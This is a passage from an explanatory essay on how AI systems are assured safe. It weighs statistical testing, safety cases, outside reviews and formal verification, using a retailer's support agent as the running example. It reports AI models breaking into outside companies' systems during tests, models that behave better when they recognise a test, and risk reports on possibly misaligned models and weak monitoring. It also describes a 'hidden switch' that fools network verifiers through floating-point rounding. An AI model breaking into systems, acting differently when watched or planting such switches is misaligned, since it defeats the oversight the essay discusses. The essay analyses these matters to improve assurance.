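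Those break-ins also show how easily a developer can miss something in its own records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the first three by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further incidents of similar severity.

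All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Engineers could have specified this failure in advance, because "this machine cannot reach the internet" is a precise statement about ordinary network settings that they can check before a test begins.

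### What 10,000 clean tests show

Developers who rely on tests need to know how much a clean result is worth. Suppose an agent fails in each conversation with probability *p*, and its failures are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through *n* test conversations without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

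(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is very close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* is about 3, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a product used a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day, yet it would have a one-in-20 chance of passing all 10,000 tests. The real failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show this.

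The retailer might want to claim that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 will disclose another customer's data. To support this with tests alone, it needs 300,000 conversations without a leak. If its checking program detects only half of all leaks, it needs 600,000. If the program detects every leak and finds one, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the retailer needs about 470,000 conversations with no second leak.

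Software tests are cheap enough to make some of this practical. If a conversation costs two cents to run and check (an invented price), 3 million conversations cost $60,000, less than most proofs. If none fail, the upper bound is one failure a day at a million uses a day. But showing that the failure rate is at most one in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure and cost $60 million.

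The cost recurs with updates because the formula describes only the version the engineers tested. After a change, they have to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. OpenAI now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and cites this as a reason to use evaluations it can run more frequently.

The National Academies committee describes an error rate of one in a billion as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It contrasts this with ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, on which the best programs label 97% of pictures correctly. The comparison is rough, since the ImageNet figure is per picture while engineers usually set such targets per hour of operation. But the committee is surely right that better training alone won't close a gap this large.

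Engineers can narrow the gap by adding other safeguards. Suppose a car's camera misses 3% of obstacles, and its radar and lidar (a laser scanner) each miss 1%. If the three fail independently, all of them miss the same obstacle three times in a million. That rate is far lower than any single sensor's, but still 3,000 times higher than one in a billion. The failures may also not be independent, since a heavy snowstorm could impair all three sensors at once.

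### Driving 275 million miles

Driverless cars are the best-documented attempt to establish safety by observation. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Put that rate into the formula, with miles in place of tests:

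*n* ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate the safety of self-driving cars by test driving alone before putting them on sale. The cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a single death, which would take a fleet of 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

Waymo has now driven about that far. Its own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Waymo accumulated those miles by running a taxi service that gives more than half a million rides a week, so most of the evidence came from an experiment in which the public took part.

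Even 270 million miles is barely enough to draw any conclusion about deaths. Human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, so a record with none would fall just short of the 95% standard. One death, even if another driver caused it, would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Injuries are much more common, so Waymo's evidence about them is stronger. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, there would be about 208 injuries over Waymo's distance, and 82% fewer would be about 37. These numbers only illustrate the scale, because Waymo counted crashes instead of injuries and chose its own comparison group. But luck can't explain a difference that large, so the remaining doubt is about whether the comparison was fair.

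The record also covers only the conditions in which the cars have driven. On November 11, California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one still had no fix. Use on real roads revealed a failure, as the industrial argument predicts, but 270 million miles of driving had not prevented it, and repairs are not always quick.

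Waymo used an old safety-engineering technique when it withdrew from the freeways. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, told Frueh that safety engineers restrict where a system operates until it is safe enough, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. A general chatbot is harder to restrict in this way than the retailer's agent, which the retailer can limit to questions about orders and to the tools the agent needs.

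### Whether the tests resemble real use

The formula assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of the real ones. If the engineers wrote 50 scripts and reworded each one 200 times, they have 10,000 conversations but perhaps not much more information than 50 would give. Testing with 10,000 polite questions about sofas also provides little evidence about whether an odd message could make the agent reveal an address. Models that can recognise a test weaken the assumption further, because they may behave better in tests than in use.

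Developers also tend to test the model rather than the whole system, and a test of the retailer's model would not have revealed a faulty cache. The National Academies committee distinguishes between evaluating a trained model and evaluating the whole system where people will use it. It found plenty of work on models, mostly on their accuracy, but little in the academic literature, the standards or engineering practice about testing whole systems after installation.

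### What a safety case contains

Test results alone don't establish that a system is safe enough, so in a safety case the developer has to connect them to a claim and state what else must be true for the claim to hold. Railway signalling suppliers, operators of military aircraft and makers of driverless cars write such cases. Engineers list the ways the system could cause harm, add a safeguard for each, and argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. How much risk is tolerable isn't a purely technical question. The National Academies committee thinks engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle it together, and notes that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than an airline passenger would today.

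A small safety case for the retailer's agent might look like this:

| Part | The retailer's agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | From January to March, with this version of the model and these database permissions, fewer than one conversation in 100,000 will disclose another customer's data |
| Argument | The agent can only repeat data that it receives. The permission check gives it only the logged-in customer's records, and tests cover the other paths, such as the cache |
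| Evidence | A proof that the permission check follows its rule; 300,000 test conversations without a leak; a week's trial with 1% of customers |
| Assumptions | The test conversations resemble real ones; the checking program recognises leaks; the supplier doesn't change the model; the person logged in is the customer |
| Counter-evidence | During the trial, one customer saw a stranger's order number. Engineers traced it to the cache, fixed the fault and repeated all the tests |

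A good reviewer would check the last row first. The 300,000 tests missed the cache fault, so passing them again shows very little about whether the repair worked. Perhaps the engineers tested one conversation at a time, and the fault appears only when many customers use the agent at once, as with the ChatGPT leak of 2023. The reviewer would ask for new tests with simultaneous users, or for a design in which customers share no cache.

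The proof in this example is one piece of evidence among several. A firm that argues for safety in this way can still use formal verification. It can use a proof for the permission check, where one is practical, and tests for the rest.

Waymo publishes an argument of this kind. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) sets out the company's approach, in which the main claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The argument covers the car's hardware, how it drives and how the service is run, so the mileage record supports only part of it.

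Safety cases can fail badly when their writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. It also found that the contractors and the officials responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. An AI developer whose product has a clean record could easily make the same mistake.

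### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

OpenAI began moving towards safety cases in September 2026, after its models had broken into other companies' systems. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

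On November 18, OpenAI announced that it had added safety cases to its risk management process. This is a real change from September, when it offered only guidelines. Safety cases can also apply earlier than a system card, which comes out when a model is already on its way to customers. But a company that both writes and judges its own safety case is strongly tempted to pass it. A safety case is much more useful if someone outside the company can find the weak step in its argument.

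### Whether outsiders can check the argument

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.) Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with an internal review and a review by METR, an outside organization. Anthropic shared an unredacted draft and other material with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

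Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is very unlikely. Four arguments support this claim, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training methods Anthropic used, and its alignment tests. From each argument alone, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

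Combining several moderate arguments into a strong one is reasonable if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned model has a 30% chance of getting past each of four checks. If the checks are independent, it gets past all of them less than 1% of the time. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance stays close to 30%. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the arguments have in common as well as how good each one is.

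METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

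This is a fairly good result for safety cases as a method. Jurkovic and colleagues could see which part of the argument supported the conclusion, and that part will get weaker as models improve. They could not have learned this from an overall safety score. The result is worse for this particular argument, because a reader who accepted Anthropic's reasons would expect the next model to be about as safe.

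The review also shows how much reviewers' conclusions depend on access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Still, if companies can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones they are willing to publish.

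In November METR had much more access and less freedom to describe what it saw. It received extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, though readers have to trust METR on those conclusions.

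METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical in its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* of February 2026, where it said that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind.

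OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, describes a closer arrangement, in which staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure room on site. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This should improve the assessors' access to evidence, though outside readers will still depend on what the assessors can publish.

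With a formal proof, readers would not have to trust METR, but nobody has managed to state "this model is not misaligned" precisely enough to prove it.

### How academic and industrial practice differ

Academics who verify AI systems and companies that sell them mostly study different objects, so their results are hard to compare.

| | Academic verification | Industrial assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Object studied | A precise property of a small network or a single component | A whole model or product, including behaviour that nobody listed |
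| Measure of success | A proof, or a better score on a benchmark for verifiers | Failure rates, resistance to attack, and whether a model crosses a danger threshold |
| Timescale | Often years | Days or weeks for tests, about a month for some repairs |
| Publication | Methods and results that other researchers can check | System cards and risk reports, with some evidence withheld |

The timescales differ partly because the products differ. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks and ten business days of access. A proof project lasting several years would have ended after that model, and probably its successors, had been replaced. The National Academies committee describes a similar contrast within engineering. Safety engineers have traditionally moved from requirements to design to testing in a fixed order, because mistakes found late cost far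 more to fix. Many software teams now repeat these steps continuously, even after release. This suits a chatbot, which its developer can update overnight, better than it suits an aircraft.

Neither academia nor industry is consistently more open in what it publishes. Academics usually share their methods, but few of the papers Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed explicitly discussed their limitations. Anthropic withheld evidence that mattered to its reviewers, but it listed ways its argument might be wrong, including that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

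The National Academies committee divides the field differently, into machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. Machine-learning researchers, in universities as well as companies, usually care about average accuracy. Safety engineers care about the worst case, as do academics who prove properties of networks. According to the committee, the two communities hardly talk to each other, and companies have put systems into public use without ensuring they had the properties needed to keep people safe. This criticism applies to the whole industrial case. A developer can diligently observe and repair a system and still be optimising average performance, while the retailer's problem is the one conversation in 100,000 that leaks an address.

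The committee doesn't think proof can replace testing. It judges that existing verification methods can't scale to give meaningful guarantees for the largest models. It recommends research on both better verification and methods for testing whole systems, and argues that combining the two will take a new engineering discipline.

Specialists in AI safety and security seem to favour evaluation for now. For its *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 of them to rate research areas from a list of 105. They judged how important each area was and how likely further work was to make progress. Six of the ten most promising approaches were about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Monitoring AI agents and studying groups of agents also rated highly.

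This ranking supports spending the next few million dollars on the industrial approach, but it doesn't show which method gives better assurance. Work that can succeed soon, such as evaluation, ranks higher. Each specialist also rated only part of the list, so some areas' ranks may be based on only a few opinions.

The same IAPS survey gives a reason to keep working on proofs. The specialists rated several areas, including access control and the security of model weights (a network's trained parameters), as very important but hard to make progress on. The retailer's permission check is a form of access control, and proofs that take less work could make progress in this area easier without anyone having to verify a language model.

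## What can be proved about a deployed AI system

Access control is easier to verify than a language model, but verifiers can prove some properties of trained networks. A network with two inputs is enough to show how these proofs work and why they get hard.

### Intervals and cases

Suppose a network takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes

*a* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*b* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

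The network's output is *b* − 2*a*, where *a* and *b* are ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. Large networks can have millions of them. The output must stay positive whenever both inputs are within ε of 1. This is a robustness property, the best-known kind in the field, which requires that a small change to the input not change the answer.

The quickest method computes the range of possible values at each step of the network. With ε = 0.1, both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *a* is at most 0.2. Their sum minus 1 is at least 0.8, so *b* is too. The output is therefore at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which proves the property for every pair of inputs in the range.

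With ε = 0.2, the same steps give *b* ≥ 0.6 and *a* ≤ 0.4, so the bound on the output is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and the proof fails. No input in the range gives −0.2, because the method combines the smallest *b* with the largest *a*, which occur at different inputs. *b* is smallest when both inputs are 0.8, where *a* is zero, and *a* is largest when *x*₁ = 1.2 and *x*₂ = 0.8, where *b* is 1.

A verifier can fix this by splitting on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂. If *x*₁ is the smaller input, or the two are equal, *a* is zero and the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which is at least 0.6. If *x*₁ is the larger, *a* equals *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the output simplifies to

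(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) − 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 3*x*₂ − *x*₁ − 1

This is at least 3 × 0.8 − 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Every pair of inputs falls into one of the two cases, so the property holds. The simplification is as necessary as the split, because a verifier that split the cases but still bounded *a* and *b* separately would get −0.2 again.

With ε = 0.3 the property is false. At *x*₁ = 1.3 and *x*₂ = 0.7, *a* is 0.6, *b* is 1 and the output is −0.2. An engineer can run the network on this counterexample and see the failure.

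| Largest change to each input | Interval bound | True minimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Intervals prove it |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Intervals fail; splitting proves it |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 | False, with a counterexample |

In general, the interval bound is 1 − 6ε and the true minimum is 1 − 4ε. The interval bound therefore proves the property only for ε below about 0.167, although the property holds for any ε below 0.25.

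Most modern verifiers combine the two methods in a procedure called branch and bound (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026). The verifier first calculates bounds. If these are inconclusive, it picks a ReLU whose sign is still undecided, splits the problem in two and calculates bounds for each half. It drops any branch it has proved safe and stops if it finds a counterexample.

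### Why exact verification gets expensive

The verifier in the example had to split only on *a*, because *b* was positive throughout the range. With *n* undecided ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, so 50 can produce more than 10¹⁵.

Good bounds remove many cases early, but probably no method can do this for every network, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly confirm a violation if it is told which ReLUs are switched on at the bad input, since the remaining problem is linear. It also means that a fast verifier would solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

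One of those problems is a logic puzzle in which each variable is true or false and a list of clauses must all hold. It takes only a few lines to turn such a puzzle into a network. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "*x* or *y* or not *z*", add the unit

max(0, *z* − *x* − *y*)

which equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Do the same for every other clause. Then, for each variable, add *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1), which is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so that half-true values don't count as solutions. The network's output is the total. It can reach zero only at a solution to the puzzle, so proving that the output is positive for all inputs between 0 and 1 is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

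Commercial networks are not trained to encode logic puzzles, and a worst-case result is weak evidence about any particular network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers can prove robustness for networks with more than a million neurons. Networks with more than a few million remain difficult. The leading tools in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these verifiers, use branch and bound with bounds that are tighter than plain intervals because they track how each value depends on the inputs.

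Further improvements tend to be useful but modest. Engineers often check a series of similar properties, such as whether a network is safe for ε = 0.2, then 0.15, then 0.17. Elsaleh and colleagues modified a verifier to store the combinations of ReLU signs it had ruled out. A combination ruled out in one region is also impossible in any smaller region inside it, so the verifier needn't check it again. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. In the worst case, each extra undecided ReLU doubles the work, so a 1.9-fold speedup isn't quite enough to handle one more in the same time.

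### Proofs about language models

Language models are harder to verify because their inputs are words, which can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.1. Researchers usually allow a list of substitutions for each word instead. Suppose the retailer has a small model that decides which messages are complaints, and a customer sends a 12-word message. If each word has five interchangeable versions, there are about 244 million ways to write the message. Inside the model each word is a list of numbers, so a verifier can draw a range around the five versions and carry it through the network, much as it did with *x*₁ and *x*₂. It might prove that the model classifies all the possible messages as complaints. The proof wouldn't cover a misspelling or the same complaint written in 13 words.

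Some proofs cover a model's whole task, if the task is simple enough. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number from a short list, a task whose right answer is easy to define. They then proved minimum accuracies for these models.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to define attention, the operation with which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text, including the mask that controls which words the model can use. It then proves that a faster, rearranged form of attention computes the same function as the plain one. Such a proof can rule out a subtle programming mistake, but it holds whether or not the model's output makes sense.

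The retailer's agent writes whole replies, which are much harder to bound than a single label. A language model chooses one word (or part of a word), adds it to the text and runs again. Even if a verifier can narrow each of 200 choices to two candidates, 2²⁰⁰ possible replies remain, or about 10⁶⁰.

Random sampling makes verification harder. The standard last step of a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability above zero. In exact arithmetic, a model that samples from the full list could therefore produce any text, including a stranger's address that it has never seen. For such a model, the claim that it never prints that address is false and so cannot be proved. Developers can cut off the least likely words, but the retailer would do better to change the specification, because its concern is disclosure rather than an address produced by chance.

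There may also be more general limits. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) extends to AI the reasoning Kurt Gödel used to show that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST, where Vassilev works, presents the result as support for continually monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026), which is sensible advice for an open-ended chatbot regardless of the result. General limits like these still allow many particular proofs. For example, it is easy to prove that a loop that counts to ten will stop, even though no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop.

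### The network that runs

All these proofs treat the network as exact mathematics. Szász and colleagues show how little it takes for a real computer to depart from that. Consider

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, and a computer using 64-bit floating-point numbers gets it right. With 32-bit numbers, it gets 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. The result can also depend on the order of operations. With 2⁵³ in place of 2²⁴, even 64-bit arithmetic gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, but 1 when it does the subtraction first.

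A malicious designer can use this as a switch. In a simplified version, the network computes *s* = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and then outputs

*s* × (good answer) + (1 − *s*) × (bad answer)

A verifier can correctly prove that a network gives only good answers in exact arithmetic, even though the same network gives only bad ones on a 32-bit machine. This can happen when the network contains a hidden switch that takes one value in exact arithmetic and another on the machine. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches that respond to the precision or order of the arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

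Interval methods can account for rounding if the number format and the exact order of additions are known. The order is usually unknown because fast chips split a long sum among many processors, and the order can vary from run to run. There are more than 34 million ways to pair up and add ten numbers, and a layer of a network may add thousands. Szász and colleagues argue that verifying the network as deployed is computationally much harder. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps rounding errors within a known limit, as a possible solution.

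How much rounding errors matter depends on who made the network and how narrow the proof's margin was. In the two-input example with ε = 0.1, the output has a margin of 0.4, and ordinary rounding errors in such a small calculation are about a millionth of that margin. In deep networks the errors compound, and Manino and colleagues report that they are large enough to invalidate many proofs. The retailer is more likely to be harmed by an accident than by a hidden switch. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 came to light through an unplanned mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

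One response is to verify the program that runs the network, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight leading verifiers for ordinary software. They wrote 912 test problems in C, each with a known answer. The problems ranged from a single function to complete networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

One problem concerns SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of a ReLU:

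*x* / (1 + |*x*|)

In exact arithmetic, the function never falls as *x* rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at *x* = 15 but about 0.93749994 at a number very slightly above 15, so a proof that relied on the function never falling would be wrong about the real program.

On average the verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11% of the problems, an incorrect one on 3%, and no useful answer on the rest. Roughly one in five of their verdicts was therefore wrong, which is a bad result for tools meant to provide certainty. The verifiers couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. There is some hope, since most of the tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after Manino and colleagues released an earlier set of problems. A second, larger set in late 2025 had a more moderate effect.

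TorchLean tries to ensure that the network being verified is the same one that is trained and run. Normally an engineer builds a network in one program, exports it to a standard file format and gives that file to a verifier. Each conversion can change something, such as how the network pads a short input or which words a mask hides, so the verifier may prove a theorem about a slightly different network. TorchLean uses a single definition, written in Lean, to run, train and verify the network. Outside verifiers can still do the hard searching, but Lean checks their results against that definition before accepting them.

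The proof doesn't cover the fast routines that run on graphics chips, which TorchLean labels as assumptions. Commercial language models depend heavily on such routines. A firm could use TorchLean today for a small network in a controller or a classifier, and would know exactly which parts it was taking on trust. The retailer couldn't use TorchLean on its rented model because it can't see the model's parameters.

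### What "helpful" would have to mean

Even a verifier that could handle a network of any size and account for rounding would need a specification of what to prove. Dodds found that most of his potential clients couldn't justify the cost of a proof, and he thinks many of them couldn't have stated the theorem either. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, he argues that a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, would be absurdly expensive but possible, because people know what a compiler should do. He argues that a verified web browser would be impossible at any price, because no one can say precisely what a browser is.

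Dodds's clients have specifications of a sort, which might be anything from a two-slide presentation to 7,000 pages of requirements. When he points out that the system does something the document forbids, the client tends to reply that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed it six months ago. Writing a new specification together is slow because it raises questions about situations the client has never considered.

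PDF is hard to specify formally, even though it has a well-kept public standard and a billion devices can open a PDF file. When a file doesn't open, people blame the program, so every PDF reader quietly repairs faulty files, each in its own way. In a large collection, Dodds writes, most files are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF for an American military research project, but it didn't match what real PDF readers do or settle what they should do.

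Dodds finds that useful specifications are usually mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They also describe what happens at a clear boundary and change little when the system changes, and users and designers agree on them. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating-system kernels have specifications like this, and those are the systems people have managed to verify.

"Helpful" and "harmless", the two qualities that developers most want from a chatbot, meet almost none of the requirements for formal proof. Suppose the retailer sells garden machinery and a customer asks how to take the guard off a shredder to clear a jam. The answer helps a customer who will unplug the machine and put the guard back, but may lead to injury if the customer does not. Both kinds of customer can send the same message and get the same reply, so no rule about messages and replies can separate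 the harmless case from the harmful one. The difference lies in what the customer does, which a specification of the agent would not cover. This is why the proposals for guaranteed safe AI add a mathematical model of the world. People also disagree about how much risk a shop should leave to its customers, and the retailer's own view may change after the first accident.

A developer could define "harmless" precisely by training a second network to score replies for harm and counting a reply as harmless if it scores below 0.5. "Every reply scores below 0.5" is then a mathematical statement about two networks. But the second network learned from examples and will sometimes be wrong, so even a proof of that statement would show only that the agent's replies get low scores. The hard part would be validating that the scores measure harm.

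This part of Dodds's argument seems right to me, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't weaken it. He expects that if AI makes proofs abundant, people will quickly verify every compiler and kernel and then get stuck, because no AI can tell them what to want.

The objection is weaker against partial specifications, which Dodds accepts. The compiler for the programming language Rust checks that programs written in the language's safe subset won't make certain memory errors, whatever else they do. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This didn't require a complete specification of each library. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) observes that people used to ask how to prove anything about a system and now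 ask what they can prove. He is optimistic about formal verification, but the label "formally verified" isn't enough to make him confident in a system, because people use it to mean many different things.

The retailer's agent has many partial specifications of this kind. For example, a refund must never exceed the price of the order, and a reply must never contain a 16-digit card number. Ordinary code can enforce both by checking the network's output and blocking any refund or reply that breaks the rule. A proof about that code holds for any network.

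### A privacy proof that ignores the network

The same approach works for the retailer's most important requirement. Let *d* be the whole customer database, *c* the customer who has logged in, and *m* the customer's message. The permission check *P* passes on only that customer's own records, *P*(*d*, *c*). The network *N* then writes

reply = *N*(*m*, *P*(*d*, *c*))

Now change everyone else's records in any way, and call the new database *d*′. Customer *c*'s own records are the same in both, so *P*(*d*, *c*) = *P*(*d*′, *c*), and therefore

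*N*(*m*, *P*(*d*, *c*)) = *N*(*m*, *P*(*d*′, *c*))

Even if the network picks words at random, the change in the records doesn't affect the probability of any possible reply, so the reply can't reveal anything about the records that changed.

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. The argument doesn't depend on any fact about *N*, so it holds even if *N* has a trillion parameters or an attacker controls it. Noninterference also corrects the faulty specification that would have stopped the agent from greeting John Smith by name. The agent may use the name because it came from this customer's own record, even if other people share it.

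The equation is true only if the network receives nothing else. The developer must not have trained it on the retailer's records. The network must not keep notes from one customer's conversation and read them in another's, or have a second tool that reaches the database without going through *P*. These conditions are still demanding, but engineers can inspect them because they concern ordinary software and company practice.

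The retailer also has to decide which records belong to whom. If a woman orders a lamp as a present for a friend, her order includes the friend's address. She needs to see that address to check the delivery, but the retailer must decide whether the friend can see the order, including the price. A proof can show that the system follows whichever rule the retailer chooses.

### Amazon's permission language

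The retailer could write the rules for *P* in Cedar, Amazon's language for permissions. A rule for reading orders might be

`permit(principal, action == Action::"readOrder", resource) when { resource.customer == principal };`

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is the order. Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something overrides any rule that permits it. A forgotten rule is therefore more likely to lock somebody out, which a customer will complain about, than to let somebody in, which a customer may never notice.

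Cedar, a language for writing access rules, is deliberately small. It has no loops, for example, so a program can translate a set of rules into logic and answer questions about every possible request. Before changing its rules, a retailer using Cedar could check whether the new version allows anything the old one refused. Tests could compare the two versions only on the requests someone chose to try.

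Amazon relies on proof for its own permissions too. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov et al., 2025) describes how its cloud business spent four years building a verified replacement for the engine that decides who may do what. The engine makes about a billion decisions a second. The project was much larger than the retailer's, and few firms could pay for it, but it shows that permission checks can be proved in a commercial system as well as in a classroom exercise.

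None of these decisions involves a language model, though one can help write the rules. Amazon also offers a tool that drafts Cedar rules for agents from plain English. The draft may be wrong, but a person can read, test and correct it, and from then on the rule applies exactly as written.

### Checking what the agent says

Permissions control what an agent can read and do, but they don't stop it from giving a customer false information. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks address this problem by comparing a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. A language model also takes part in every check.

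Suppose the retailer accepts returns within 30 days if the item is unused and wasn't in a sale. In logic, an item is returnable exactly when

days ≤ 30 and not used and not in sale

A customer writes, "I got a lamp in your sale three weeks ago and haven't opened it. Can I send it back?" The agent says yes, because returns are open for 30 days. A language model translates the exchange into logic: days = 21, used = false, in sale = true, and the agent claims the item is returnable. A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, finds that the claim contradicts the retailer's return rule. The retailer can then block the answer or have the agent try again.

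The solver's result is a proof about the translation. If the model misses the word "sale" and leaves that fact open, the solver reports that the answer might be right or wrong depending on missing facts. If the model wrongly records that the lamp wasn't in the sale, the solver will prove that a false answer is valid.

| Step | Who or what does it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the written policy into logical rules | A language model drafts them; the retailer reviews them | Human review and tests |
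| Turn each question and answer into logic | A language model, every time | Comparison of several translations |
| Compare the answer with the rules | A solver | Proof |
| Block, correct or send the answer | The retailer's code | Tests, or a proof if the retailer wants one |

Amazon has several models translate the same text into formal logic and reports when they disagree. This should catch many mistakes, though the models can also agree on a wrong translation. Amazon has advertised accuracy of up to 99% for these checks. A valid proof has no error rate, so the remaining 1% presumably comes from translation errors. At a 1% error rate, a product that answers a million questions a day would give 10,000 wrong verdicts a day.

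The checks are probably still worth having. They can catch a confidently stated mistake about the returns policy and identify the rule it breaks. A second chatbot asked for its opinion might not do this reliably. But the retailer shouldn't describe the result to customers as a mathematical guarantee.

The translation problem disappears when the agent acts instead of talking. To issue a refund, it has to call a tool with an order number and an amount. These are already structured data, so a rule that no refund may exceed the order's price can apply to them directly. Byron Cook of AWS discusses both policy checks and future guardrails for agents in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. I expect guardrails on actions to give a firmer guarantee than policy checks, but they could still allow a refund within the limit to a customer who lied about a lamp being broken.

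### The software and machines underneath

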